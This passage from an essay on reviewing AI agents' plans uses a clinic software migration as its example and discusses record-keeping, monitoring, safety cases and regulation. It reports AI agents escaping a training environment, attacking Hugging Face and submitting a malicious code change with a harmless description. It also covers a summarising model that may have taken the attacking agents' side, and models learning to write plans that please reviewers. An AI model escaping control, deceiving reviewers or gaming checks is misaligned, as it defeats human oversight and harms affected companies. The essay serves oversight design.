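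In September, OpenAI recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can edit them later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would help with deletions, but if the software recorded a false command, the storage would preserve it. The record therefore has to come from a machine that the agent doesn't control. For the clinic's plan, the old server's connection log is better evidence than the model's account of which connections it made.

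The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Some seem to have thought that nobody recorded it. This made their motives unusually easy to study, but it would be unwise to expect the same next time.

#### Who read the records

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model.

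The results show why the critics Drexler describes need to be independent. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description. The copy of the model that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another copy to look again, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had lied, but had no specific evidence that it had.

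The investigators also couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test whether it would still have joined the attack if one sentence of its instructions had been changed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. A developer could let investigators run a model in a sealed system, even when there is an obvious reason to lock it away because it has just helped to attack another company. There is little reason to deny them access to a model that has only planned a clinic's migration.

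#### Replaying a record

Saved records can also serve as evidence that someone can rerun. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring in place, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the monitoring system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

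This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the new monitors knowing what the July attack looked like. A September incident is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes.

### What existing rules cover

None of the main documentation duties requires a model to explain an individual plan. The closest in wording is Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which lists the technical documentation that makers of high-risk AI systems must keep. This documentation must include the key design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", but those are choices about the AI system, not about the plans it produces. A developer could fully document why it built a planning model as it did, and the model could still propose a 40-step plan without giving a reason for any step.

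The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which would help someone reconstruct what a system did. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. A general-purpose model that plans a clinic's switch to new software would probably fall into neither group.

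OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles severe risks under the EU Act and a California law. It, too, applies to whole models.

#### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has moved a little closer to reviewing single activities. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

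Several of OpenAI's guidelines resemble the duties above. The Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the guidelines call for several senior managers to review each safety case, each with the power to veto the run. The managers in charge of a run should answer for the case, including in their performance reviews. Developers should also be able to identify everything they have used a misaligned model for, such as generating training data or grading other models. This traceability serves the same purpose as marking links as suspect after a change.

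The guidelines cover training but not deployment, which is when a clinic would use the model. Thezvi calls the list a good one to aspire to, but doubts that following all of it would produce a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is uneasy about safety cases that work by listing the remaining risks, and wants developers to treat an attempted breach as an incident even if it is blocked. The same worry about lists applies to requiring a model to state unknowns, since it can list only those it has identified.

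By November, OpenAI had made running its models depend on approval. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in the Russian outlet The Insider, describes a system that gives each research task an identifier and requires an approved safety justification for any task in which a model acts as an agent. The software checks for permission before a model produces an answer. Permission is denied if someone has stopped the task, and everything stops if the permission system fails.

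This is a useful model for the clinic's fingerprint check, especially the last feature. But based on The Insider's description, it confirms only that a task was approved, not that each action matches what the reviewers approved.

### Objections

#### Cost

A forty-step plan with eight items per step has 320 entries. At two minutes each, a reviewer would need more than ten and a half hours to read them, before rerunning any of the checks cited as evidence. A model can write such entries far faster than anyone can check them.

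Sampling deals with much of this. Reading ten full entries takes about two hours and 40 minutes. The model still has to complete all 40, since the reviewer could choose any of them, but the unread ones take up almost none of the clinic's time. Links and a log could be enough for a plan with no irreversible steps and no effect on anyone else.

#### Delay

Reviews slow things down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that safety cases and stronger evidence requirements delay the company's releases, and presents the delay as worthwhile. The clinic can wait a week for its new records system, but a hospital whose network is under attack can't wait ten minutes.

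For urgent work, reviewers can approve a few actions in advance, preferably reversible ones such as disconnecting a computer. OpenAI's guidelines apply the same idea to training. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. Irreversible steps should still go through review, even when the work is urgent, because nobody can correct them afterward.

#### Disclosure of sensitive detail

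A complete record of the clinic's plan would include administrator accounts, a map of its network and possibly patients' names. Developers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and it limited the report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

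The usual answer is to show the reviewer more than the public sees. The clinic's reviewer can work at the clinic with invented patients. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed with four organisations on its next outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get some of the access that OpenAI's own researchers have, including to training data and monitoring systems.

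One of the four, Apollo Research, has published its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. That last right is worth copying because readers then learn where evidence is missing, even though they still can't see it.

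Such terms don't remove a softer pressure, which is the reviewer's wish to be invited back. METR admitted that while drafting and editing its report, it was aware that a harsh one might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. A clinic's reviewer who hopes for more work from the same developer would feel a similar pressure and might not mention it.

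#### Records written to please reviewers

The most serious objection is that a model may get better at satisfying the eight duties without getting better at planning. Drexler's arrangement could make this worse. If critics reject badly explained plans, the remaining plans will be well explained, but some will still be bad. Repeated attempts add to the problem, because a flawed plan with a 30% chance of passing one review has a 97% chance of passing at least one of ten independent reviews (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The reviewer should therefore see every earlier version of a plan and the reasons for its rejection.

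Models will also learn what reviewers like if developers train them by rewarding plans that reviewers approve, much as OpenAI's sneaky prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions. OpenAI's September guidelines address part of this problem by hiding the model's reasoning from the automatic graders that reward it. Developers could likewise keep reviewers' verdicts on plans out of training, but they would lose an easy source of improvement, and some probably won't do it.

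The better defence is to rely on checks that don't depend on how well the model writes. A good explanation doesn't affect whether a comparison script detects the altered allergy, and it doesn't let an account contact the pharmacies without permission. Four of the duties have such checks: assumptions, effects, evidence and matching versions. Dates have one too, provided the model can't alter the clock or the log.

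The links, rejected options and unknowns are harder to check, because the reviewer has to judge whether something important is missing from a text that may have been written to look complete. It helps to ask people who haven't read the plan, such as the nurse, who knew about the vaccination report because she sends it.
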